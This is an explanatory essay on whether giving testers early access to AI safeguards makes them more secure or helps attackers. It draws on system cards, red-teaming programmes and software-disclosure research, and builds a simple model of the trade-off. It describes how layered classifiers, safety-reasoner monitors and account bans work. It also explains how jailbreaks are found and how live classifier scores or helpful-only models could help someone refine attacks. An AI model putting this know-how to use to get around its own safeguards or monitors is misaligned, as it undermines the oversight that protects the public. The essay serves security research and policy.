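# Does early access to AI safeguards make them more secure or help attackers prepare?

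## What early access to safeguards involves

A safeguard is any measure developers use to try to stop a large AI model from helping people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. Before they release a model to everyone, developers often let outsiders test its safeguards, a practice called prerelease access or early access. The outsiders may be government testers, hired specialists, selected customers or, occasionally, anyone who wants to try. People who work on AI security disagree about whether early access makes safeguards harder to defeat after release.

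Early access could plausibly make safeguards more secure or help attackers prepare. Outsiders find flaws that a developer's own staff have missed, and the developer can then fix them before anyone does damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it aimed to work with partners to find the major ways round its safeguards before malicious users do. But someone who has a month of early access can also use it to practise getting past the safeguards. If they keep a method quiet or pass it to a friend, it may still work on launch day. Even after the developer patches a flaw, the person who found it still knows what they learnt about how the system is built.

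### One request and the layers it meets

A modern safeguard system has several layers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes one such system in unusual detail. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Suppose an ordinary user asks GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to write malicious software that spreads from machine to machine.

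The model itself will probably decline, because OpenAI trained it to. This training, called refusal training, sometimes fails. On test prompts about severe biological misuse, some taken from earlier attacks, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time.

If the user words the request so that the model starts to comply, the next obstacle is a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Sol has two kinds. Activation classifiers track the model's internal activity as it writes. If the pattern suggests that something harmful is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the answer is harmful. A topical classifier is cruder. It runs on every conversation and determines only whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

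Conversations that these classifiers flag go to a slower language model for monitoring, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It identifies which category of a written threat policy an answer belongs to and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. The cheaper classifiers screen conversations first because running a reasoning model on all of them would be expensive. On a deliberately hard test set, the classifiers and the reasoner together caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

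OpenAI can still act against a user who gets past all of these safeguards once. Repeated flags, including those from failed attempts, send the account to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, after which OpenAI may tighten the account's restrictions, suspend it or ban it.

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, along similar lines. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a probe that screens the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier model. When the two together block a request, an older and weaker model usually answers it instead. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent. Because of this buffer, which it calls the safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches little of value. Legitimate users lose access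 as a result, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks extract only one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak works across many different prohibited requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get accurate harmful information.

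Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm takes many steps, and a universal jailbreak, once found, can be reused for each of them. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. For example, an attacker might need fifty narrow tricks in a row, each of which works nine times in ten. If the attempts are independent and one failure ends the effort, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. A real attacker can retry, but each failure may put another flag on the account.

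There is no common standard for what counts as a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a method qualified only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. For GPT-5.6, a method had to produce prohibited output on multiple examples, which OpenAI used as an initial screen before longer tests. For Fable 5, Anthropic reserved the term for methods that unblock most or all cyber tasks. Counts of universal jailbreaks found in different models may therefore not be comparable.

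In a draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 launch, a jailbreak scores higher if it is broad, if it takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have, if it needs less effort to turn into an attack, and if attackers could more easily get hold of it. The score for ease of discovery is zero for a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the maximum for one already in public circulation. On this scale, the danger of a flaw depends partly on who found it and what that person did next, which is why the choice of early testers matters.

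### What a tester may receive

At minimum, a developer can offer testers the model with its safeguards on. Testers send requests and see answers or blocks, much as customers will after launch. Even this basic access varies, because testers can run thousands of automated attempts through a programming interface but not through a chat window.

Developers may also share information about the safeguards. The main recipients have been the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), two government bodies that test AI systems. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave them documented vulnerabilities, real-time classifier scores, the specific requests its policy prohibits, and details of the safeguards' architecture. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let UK AISI and four private firms read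 the safety reasoner's written reasoning and see classifier verdicts in real time. UK AISI also had the exact policy wording.

Inside access shows testers what ordinary users cannot see. An ordinary user whose request fails sees only another block, but a tester who can see the classifier's score knows whether the last change brought the request closer to getting through. OpenAI evidently thinks some of this kind of information would also help attackers, since it left details out of its public account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards for that reason.

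Finally, a tester may receive a version of the model with safeguards removed, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. Testers can see what a real harmful answer from this model looks like, so they can tell a genuine breach from a vague or mistaken reply. They can also develop an attack on the helpful-only model and then refine it against one defence after another. Anyone who has this version needs no jailbreak, so leaking it would be worse than leaking any single bypass. But using it mainly teaches a person what the model can do, and rather little about how to get past its classifiers.

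Developers can combine these kinds of access. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance, and switched off account bans for the testers. OpenAI argued that real attackers have none of this, so some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach.

### Who gets access

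Government institutes usually see the most. They work with developers under voluntary agreements and owe them a report of what they find, but they also have other audiences. The AI Security Institute aims to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems, and it can also publish its findings. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The article puts the institute's government backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million this year for the US centre.

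The agreements are voluntary, so political decisions can interrupt them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed the decision. The US government's own scheme for testing models' hacking abilities before release is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

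The next group is contracted red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Developers vet them largely through the contract and past dealings. The four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 had access from 3 June 2026, for more than a month, and OpenAI had worked with such firms over many launches. Red teams must report their findings on the tasks the developer sets. OpenAI values the knowledge of its safeguards that these testers build up from one launch to the next, but a sceptic would see that knowledge as the risk.

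Developers also give early access to individuals through invited bug bounties, in which they choose outsiders and pay them for reporting flaws. Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan ran a private contest of this kind on Fable 5. Participants had to pass verification, worked inside a fixed interface with no direct programming access, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic conceded that the verification requirements had reduced the number of attempts, so the search for flaws was less thorough. Bounty hunters keep to the agreement chiefly for the money, which was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's earlier invited programme. A hunter who finds one and stays silent loses that reward, but this is a weaker incentive to report than an institute or a contractor has.

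In a preview, selected customers get access to a model before its general release so that they can use it. This is often one step in a staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Such customers may see a model with fewer restrictions than the public will ever get, because their work requires it. The developer vets them as organisations, and their main duty is to keep to the permitted uses. Any safeguard flaws they report are a by-product of using the model. The early customers whose comments Anthropic published with the Fable 5 launch had run their own tests to find out what the model could do for them.

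The public gets access through open challenges. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get an older Claude model, protected by new classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic did not vet participants and could only ask them to follow its disclosure policy. The task was easier than a real attack because the classifiers stayed unchanged throughout and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer counted. In 2026, the public half of the Gray Swan contest used Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. People can therefore get early access to safeguards without getting access to the new model.

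### The comparison that matters

Early access is worth having if it makes safeguards more secure after launch than they would have been after the same launch without it. "Secure" here means that an attacker needs more time, skill or money to get harmful help. Without early access, developers would still test their safeguards. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and would presumably have done so anyway. Outsiders would also still attack the safeguards, since everyone can try them from the first day of general release. Early access changes which outsiders go first and how much of a head start they get.

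A model launches either with early access or without it, so the two outcomes can't be compared directly. Comparing different models is a poor substitute, because developers test hardest when a model is most capable, which is also when they add the most protection. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 in the same release as its most intensive testing. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cyber safeguards in the month before the Fable 5 launch, and it also widened the safety margin. If either model resisted attack better than its predecessor, outside testing would explain only an unknown share of the improvement.

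The number of flaws found before release doesn't show how many remain. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. A long list of fixed flaws may mean that testers have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. The value of each fix also depends on rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by a second party, because fixing a flaw protects nobody if no attacker would ever have found it without inside access.

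Attack success rates, which give the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited output, have a similar weakness. OpenAI cut the rate from 10% to zero for the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found, but that result does not show how well the safeguards would block a different attack.

Testers also leave with knowledge that a count of flaws doesn't capture. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's contractors, built an attack on an earlier version of the Fable 5 safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. An attack is said to transfer when it still works on a version or model other than the one it was built against. This one transferred only with extra work, but a tester with worse intentions could have done the same work in private.

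A short list of findings is no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. UK AISI was still testing the model at launch. It cautioned that the time and effort it had spent did not measure the model's relative robustness, because the testing window was short and it was still adapting its methods.

A calm launch proves little either. Attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet, and developers can report only the misuse they detect. A launch may also be calm because the safeguards have a wide safety margin, or because more capable attackers weren't interested. Observers may also disagree about whether a launch was calm. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) describes the model as jailbroken, while Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a hacker's public claim to have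 broken the model did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. A real bypass in launch week would not by itself count against early access, because the person who found it may never have had early access. One would need to know where the method came from and whether the person who developed it had begun work before the release.

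## When early access should help and when it should harm, in theory

Security specialists debated whether to let outsiders examine a defence long before AI safeguards existed. They were considering ciphers and ordinary software, so their conclusions only partly apply to AI. Their arguments still help identify the quantities that matter most, which are how often attackers would have found a flaw anyway and how often the defender can fix it.

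### Secrets that are hard to replace

Auguste Kerckhoffs published a survey of military ciphers in 1883. His principle, as set out in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers should therefore assume that attackers know how a system works, but they don't have to publish that information. An AI developer can plan for attackers who know how its classifiers work and still decline to explain them.

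People usually cite the principle as a slogan against "security through obscurity". In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe point out that people often forget another of Kerckhoffs's requirements, that users must be able to change the key whenever they like. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that a system should have few secrets and that its owner should be able to replace them easily. For example, an army that loses its key can choose another and keep the same cipher.

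AI safeguards have no key in this sense. An attacker mainly wants to know the boundary between the requests a classifier blocks and those it allows. That boundary comes from training, so developers can't replace it quickly. They can retrain the classifier, but the new version may share many of the old one's weak points. This is a poor design by Kerckhoffs's standards, and what early testers learn about the boundary may stay useful for a long time.

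Secrecy can still delay attackers. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Swire distinguishes the first attack on a defence from later ones. Hidden defences work well against a first attack, but much less well once attackers can probe repeatedly and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that anyone can run a program as often as an attack requires. Swire replied, as quoted in Aitel's post *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), that this isn't true when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access.

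After general release, an attacker whom the developer bans from a hosted model such as GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 can try to open another account and continue. Before release, outsiders can probe the model only if they have early access. A preview therefore lets some people start repeated probing sooner, which is the most direct harm of early access.

Swire also argues that publishing helps defenders most when many separate parties have to protect themselves and nobody can reach them all privately, and least when a single hierarchy can put better defences in place. An AI developer is in the second position, because it alone changes the safeguards and can talk to chosen testers in private. It can therefore get most of the defensive benefit without publishing. For ordinary software, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full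 public disclosure than after limited disclosure.

### When testers and attackers gain equally

The same dispute arose over open-source software. Advocates claimed that it was safer because anyone could inspect it, and opponents replied that attackers could inspect it too. In 2002, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

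The proof depends on how testing uncovers bugs. Testers find the obvious ones first, and each rarer bug takes longer. In a large system with bugs of many degrees of rarity, the failure rate after *t* hours of testing is roughly K/*t*, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. If hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, but only for attackers, their success rate falls by a factor of λ. If it also slows the testers, they do only 1/λ as much effective testing and leave more bugs behind. The two effects cancel, and the attackers' success rate is K/*t* again.

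Inside access is meant to avoid this cancellation by letting a tester remove more flaws in an hour than an attacker could find in the same time. A public challenge that offers only ordinary access lacks this advantage. Anderson also gives a reason to expect the advantage to fade. Commercial software firms first tested with staff who could read the source code, then with tens of thousands of outsiders who could not. He argued that even if the staff were a hundred times as efficient, the outsiders' much greater total effort would soon outweigh the staff's contribution. Similarly, a few dozen testers with inside access may make a large difference on launch day but a small one after a year of public use, if the developer keeps fixing what the public finds.

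Anderson's result assumes random testing, enough bugs for statistics to apply, and fixes that introduce no new bugs. In a 2005 restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson noted that some people had misread the result as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones.

Much of the 2002 paper is about how reality departs from the ideal. Vendors may not act on reports. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them, and another vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame. If a developer behaves like this, early access lets attackers practice without helping users. Testers also differ in what they notice. Software that one person has tested until it seems reliable often shows new bugs as soon as a second person tries it, so there is good reason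 to bring in outsiders even when a developer's own staff have worked for months.

The most worrying departure for AI developers involves rare bugs. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours on average. A defender who works for a million hours has roughly a one in a thousand chance of having found the bug the attacker found. The defender would remove about a thousand bugs in that time, which would raise the attacker's expected wait from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

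### Whether fixing a flaw protects anyone

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned whether looking for flaws was worth the effort. His paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005, considers a well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the vendor announces a fix. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines that don't have the fix yet. Rescorla calls the damage from these break-ins C_pub.

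If the researcher says nothing, there may be no cost. Harm follows only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability *p*. Society then pays for a period of secret attacks, C_priv, and also for the public attacks once the flaw becomes known. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, reporting would do more good than harm only when rediscovery was more than 80% likely.

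Rescorla doubted that rediscovery was anywhere near so likely. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, discoveries in a given piece of software should slow down over time. Records for four operating systems showed no clear slowdown. Even an analysis of the wider data that was biased towards finding a slowdown gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years. If the supply hardly shrinks, two people will seldom find the same flaw. Ozment (2005) answered with cleaner data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, concluding that the supply might well be shrinking and that rediscovery was too common to ignore.

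The calculation favors early access more for AI than for conventional software, because most of C_pub comes from announcements and slow patching. The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguard for every user at once and need not announce what was wrong with it. Rescorla conceded in a footnote that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them. He worried that attackers would study the patches to find the flaws, but users of a hosted model never receive the patch. The main remaining risk is that a tester, or someone a tester talks to, might misuse the flaw, and that depends on who the testers are. Rescorla's other doubt applies equally to AI, since fixing some jailbreaks may achieve little if the supply is nearly endless.

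### Where fixes are hard

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared misuse. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides relied too heavily on that comparison. Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and is easy to distribute. Attackers also had a fair chance of finding the flaw without the disclosure.

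Disclosure looks worse where these conditions don't hold. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Some misuse of AI is even harder to fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

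Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, and safeguards on a hosted model are a mixed case. Fixes spread more easily than almost any software patch because the developer installs them centrally, but it is less certain that a good fix exists. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish weaknesses that a superficial change can remove from those built into a system's fundamentals. A developer can quickly block one wording of a harmful request, but may find it much harder to remove a model's general tendency to comply when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form. UK AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 like those already blocked, which suggests that at least some weaknesses are of the harder kind.

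Their paper also contains the best argument for keeping classifier details secret. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, and a detector for its articles. When they kept only the articles that passed the detector, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was first trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. A classifier is a kind of detector, and a tester who sees its live scores can use them as a filter in much the same way. If the testers are trustworthy, the developer can train the classifier on whatever gets through, which also worked for Grover, but a dishonest tester would keep those examples to themselves.

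Leaked information helps some attackers far more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. For a finished universal jailbreak, this zone includes many people, since using one may take little skill. A description of how the classifiers fit together helps only people who could build an attack from it, and the most skilled of them might have worked out the design anyway.

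### A simple model

A small model can combine these arguments. It is an illustration, none of the authors above proposed it, and its numbers are invented.

Take any flaw that the developer's own staff would miss. With early access, outside testers find and report it with probability *d*, and the developer then fixes it before launch with probability *f*, so testing removes it with probability *df*. Attackers learn of the flaw during the preview with probability *a*. A dishonest or careless tester could leak it, or an attacker could get in under false pretences. After launch, attackers find the flaw on their own with probability *b*. Assume for now that these events are independent.

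Without early access, attackers exploit a share *b* of the flaws. With it, a flaw does harm only if it survives testing and attackers learn of it either before or after launch. The share they exploit is

(1 − *df*)(*a* + *b* − *ab*).

The term *ab* prevents double counting of flaws that attackers would have found at both stages. Early access helps when this share is smaller than *b*, which is the case when

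*df* > *a*(1 − *b*) / (*a* + *b* − *ab*).

Suppose *b* is 0.2, meaning attackers would find a fifth of the flaws after launch with or without early access. For a small group of vetted testers, *a* might be 0.01, and early access helps if testing removes more than about 4% of the flaws. If anyone can join, *a* might be 0.2, and testing has to remove more than about 44%.

Now suppose testers find 30% of the flaws and the developer fixes 80% of those, so testing removes 24% of all flaws. With vetted testers, the share of flaws that attackers exploit falls from 20% to about 16%. With open access, it rises from 20% to about 27%, even though the developer makes the same repairs.

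The developer's ability to fix flaws matters as much as the testers' ability to find them. If the developer could fix only a tenth of what the testers reported, testing would remove 3% of all flaws, and even the vetted preview would do slightly more harm than good. This illustrates Shevlane and Dafoe's point about flaws that are hard to fix.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much attackers would find by themselves:

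| Chance that attackers find a flaw after launch (*b*) | Share testing must remove, vetted testers (*a* = 0.01) | Share testing must remove, open access (*a* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 5% |

The top row is close to the case Rescorla described, where attackers would rarely find the flaws that testers find. Early access is hard to justify there, since most of the work goes into fixing flaws that nobody would have exploited. In the bottom row, attackers will soon find nearly every flaw anyway, so a head start gives them little. A developer that expects determined attackers should therefore be more willing to open its safeguards to testers than one that expects hardly any.

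### Few flaws or many

A single universal jailbreak may be enough for an attacker. If so, the developer cares about the chance that attackers find at least one, rather than the share of flaws they exploit.

Suppose attackers find each remaining flaw with probability 0.05. With ten flaws, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If testing removes five of them, the chance falls to about 23%. With a hundred flaws, the chance is over 99%, and removing fifty lowers it only to about 92%. Testing halves the number of flaws in both cases, but the second case takes ten times as many fixes and reduces the chance of a breach by much less.

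The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in 2014 whether flaws in software are "dense or sparse", and specialists still disagree. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always has more flaws to find. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are plentiful across all software, but that enough effort can make them scarce in a single product such as the Chrome browser. This is encouraging for AI developers, who have only a few safeguard systems to protect. But testers can make flaws scarce only if the product stays unchanged long enough for them to catch up, and developers often retrain models and classifiers.

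Developers could try to estimate the number with a method that Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrows from biologists who count frogs. The biologists catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and release them. A week later they catch 62, of which six have marks. Since about a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was about a tenth of the population, so the pond holds roughly 400 frogs. Geer proposes hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same software and counting how many of their findings overlap.

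The same method could work for jailbreaks. If one team finds 20, another finds 15 and they have three in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 3, or 100. If they have twelve in common, it is 25. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams find the same easy flaws, they will underestimate how many hard ones remain. Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is also harder than checking whether a frog is marked. Even so, a developer can learn more about what remains from the overlap between teams than from the total number of findings.

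### What the model leaves out

The assumption that testers and attackers find flaws independently distorts these results the most. When Rescorla's paper appeared, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that the bugs he found were very often ones that others were likely to find too. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. If Simon is right, testing helps much more than the model predicts. Suppose a safeguard has ten easy flaws, each of which attackers would find with probability 0.3, and ninety hard ones, each of which they would find with probability 0.005. The chance of at least one breach is about 98%, and removing the ten easy flaws cuts it to about 36%. Schneier similarly argued that although software flaws may be plentiful, removing many of the easy ones still greatly improves security.

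Inside access may weaken this effect, since it exposes some flaws that ordinary attackers would almost never reach. To remove the flaws that attackers will find, developers need some testers with ordinary access.

The model also treats a flaw as either found or not found, which leaves out the effort needed to find it. If fixes raise the time needed for a jailbreak from an afternoon to three months, many attackers will give up, even though the flaw is still there. Early access can reduce that effort by letting attackers do part of the work before launch. A method that is ready on launch day also does more damage than one that attackers find six months later.

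Flaws also come in classes, and discovering a new class can lead defenders to many related flaws. For this reason, Rescorla exempted research into new classes of flaw from his criticism. If a tester reports a new way of disguising requests, the developer may be able to train a classifier against the whole approach, so that one report removes dozens of flaws. But an attacker who learns the approach during a preview could produce another variant after the developer blocks the first. Whether early access helps then depends on whether the developer fixes the whole class or only the examples it has seen.

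Fixes can also introduce new flaws. Suppose half of them each introduce one, which attackers find after launch with the same probability of 0.2. The share of flaws that testing must remove then rises from 44% to about 62% for open access, and from 4% to about 7% for vetted testers. A developer that rushes changes in the last days before launch should expect more new flaws than one that leaves time to test its fixes.

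A safeguard can work without stopping every attempt if it slows attackers enough for the developer to notice them and close their accounts. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) raises the possibility that a system could become more secure by learning the methods of the attackers who probe it. Someone who practises on a preview leaves a record of failed attempts, which the developer can use to train its classifiers. Testers who are exempt from bans can practise with less risk, although their attempts may still appear in the logs.

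An attacker who finds a jailbreak during a preview must also decide whether to keep it for launch. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a mathematical model of this kind of choice for governments that stockpile software flaws, since using a flaw today may prevent its use later. The model's two main concepts are persistence and stealth. Persistence is the chance that a flaw stays undiscovered while its owner leaves it unused. Stealth, as the University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* explains, is the ability of a method to stay undiscovered when someone uses it.

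A hoarded jailbreak will last longer in a small preview, because fewer other testers might find it. Adding testers makes hoarding riskier by raising *d*, but it also raises *a*, because one of them is more likely to be dishonest. Which effect is larger depends on whom the developer adds.

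## What software, cryptography and voting systems show

Software makers have recorded security flaws for decades, and researchers have used those records to estimate how often two people find the same flaw and whether flaws ever become scarce. A few well-documented cases also show how owners responded when outsiders attacked a system before anyone depended on it.

### How often two people find the same flaw

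Two estimates of rediscovery from 2017 seem to conflict. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. They looked almost entirely at flaws rated high or critical, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party had reported it independently. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) were rediscovered.

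| Software | Flaws examined | Flaws reported by more than one party | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries occurred within a month of the original report. About a fifth of the rediscovered flaws in Chrome, and around 30% of those in Firefox and Android, had at least two duplicate reports, and one flaw had eleven. Herr and colleagues suggest that these flaws may be easier to find. If so, that would support Thor Lancelot Simon's objection to Rescorla that different people tend to find the same bugs.

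*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research institute RAND Corporation, found a much lower rate. The data covered 207 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, which an anonymous group had collected privately between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full fourteen years. Exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before the flaws behind them became public.

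The gap probably arises because the two teams studied different flaws and different finders. The length of the observation period can't explain it, since within three months of the first report, other people had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, against RAND's figure of less than 1%. The private group wanted flaws useful for breaking into computers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading the code. A stockpile also leaves out any flaw the public has already found, which removes many of the easy ones. Herr and colleagues, by contrast, counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to the developer, even if both had used the same popular tool.

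Both rates have weaknesses. Herr and colleagues could see a second discovery only if someone reported it, and people have little reason to report a flaw after the patch is out. Criminals don't report flaws at all. Records are also incomplete; two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. These gaps make the measured rate lower than the true one. Other errors inflate the measured rate. Some bounty hunters submit one flaw under several names, and the first version of the paper counted some duplicates that Google's automated testing had generated. Correcting such errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. The RAND sample is small, and other researchers can't check it because it remains secret.

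Neither team measured how often a malicious attacker would find a flaw that a friendly tester has found, which is what an AI developer most wants to know. Ablon and Bogart would have liked to compare their group's stockpile with a hostile group's, but they used public discoveries as a stand-in and called the assumption behind this weak. Still, the two rates give a plausible range. Probably, a tester with inside access who digs for weeks finds flaws more like those in the RAND stockpile, and a member of the public who tries the obvious things finds flaws more like those in the browser records.

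All these rates are far below the 80% needed to justify reporting in the example based on Rescorla's inequality. With a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, reporting a flaw reduces harm only if secret attacks would do about seven times as much damage as the attacks that follow an announcement, or about sixteen times as much at RAND's yearly rate. That condition is hard to meet for ordinary software, but less so for a hosted model. In the simple model of help and harm, a preview for vetted testers does more good than harm at these rates if testing removes more than about 6% or 14% of the flaws.

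### Whether flaws run out

Rescorla had found no clear sign that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed one operating system, OpenBSD, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. They traced each reported flaw to the version that had introduced it, so they could separate old code, where the supply of flaws might run down, from new code that kept adding to it.

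In the latest version of the system, 61% of the lines dated from before the first version Ozment and Schechter studied and had not changed since. The original code accounted for 62% of the reported flaws. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws in this code became rarer over the period. Code that the developers had added or altered in later versions had at most 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines (about one per 30,000), although Ozment and Schechter expected that figure to rise as people found more.

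In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, even though today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This suggests much of the improvement came from fixing old code. Reports can also drop because people stop looking for vulnerabilities, but that is hard to believe of a browser as widely used as Firefox.

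So flaws can become scarcer, but in OpenBSD this happened slowly. People took more than two and a half years to find half of the flaws that were eventually reported in the original code. At a steady rate with that half-life, a month of searching would find only about 2% of them. Paid testers working full time would be faster, and easy flaws turn up first, but a preview of a few weeks is short by this standard. The decline also occurred in code that nobody had changed, whereas AI developers often retrain their classifiers.

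### The quiet period after a release

Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the program has the most of them. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested whether security flaws follow the same pattern, using 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. For each release, it compared the time from launch to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second.

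The first wait was longer than the second in 62% of releases. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, rising to 1.8 for major releases. Clark and colleagues call this the honeymoon effect. The effect is moderate, since the first wait would be longer in half of all releases if launch made no difference. But if attackers had found the easiest flaws first, the first wait should usually have been shorter.

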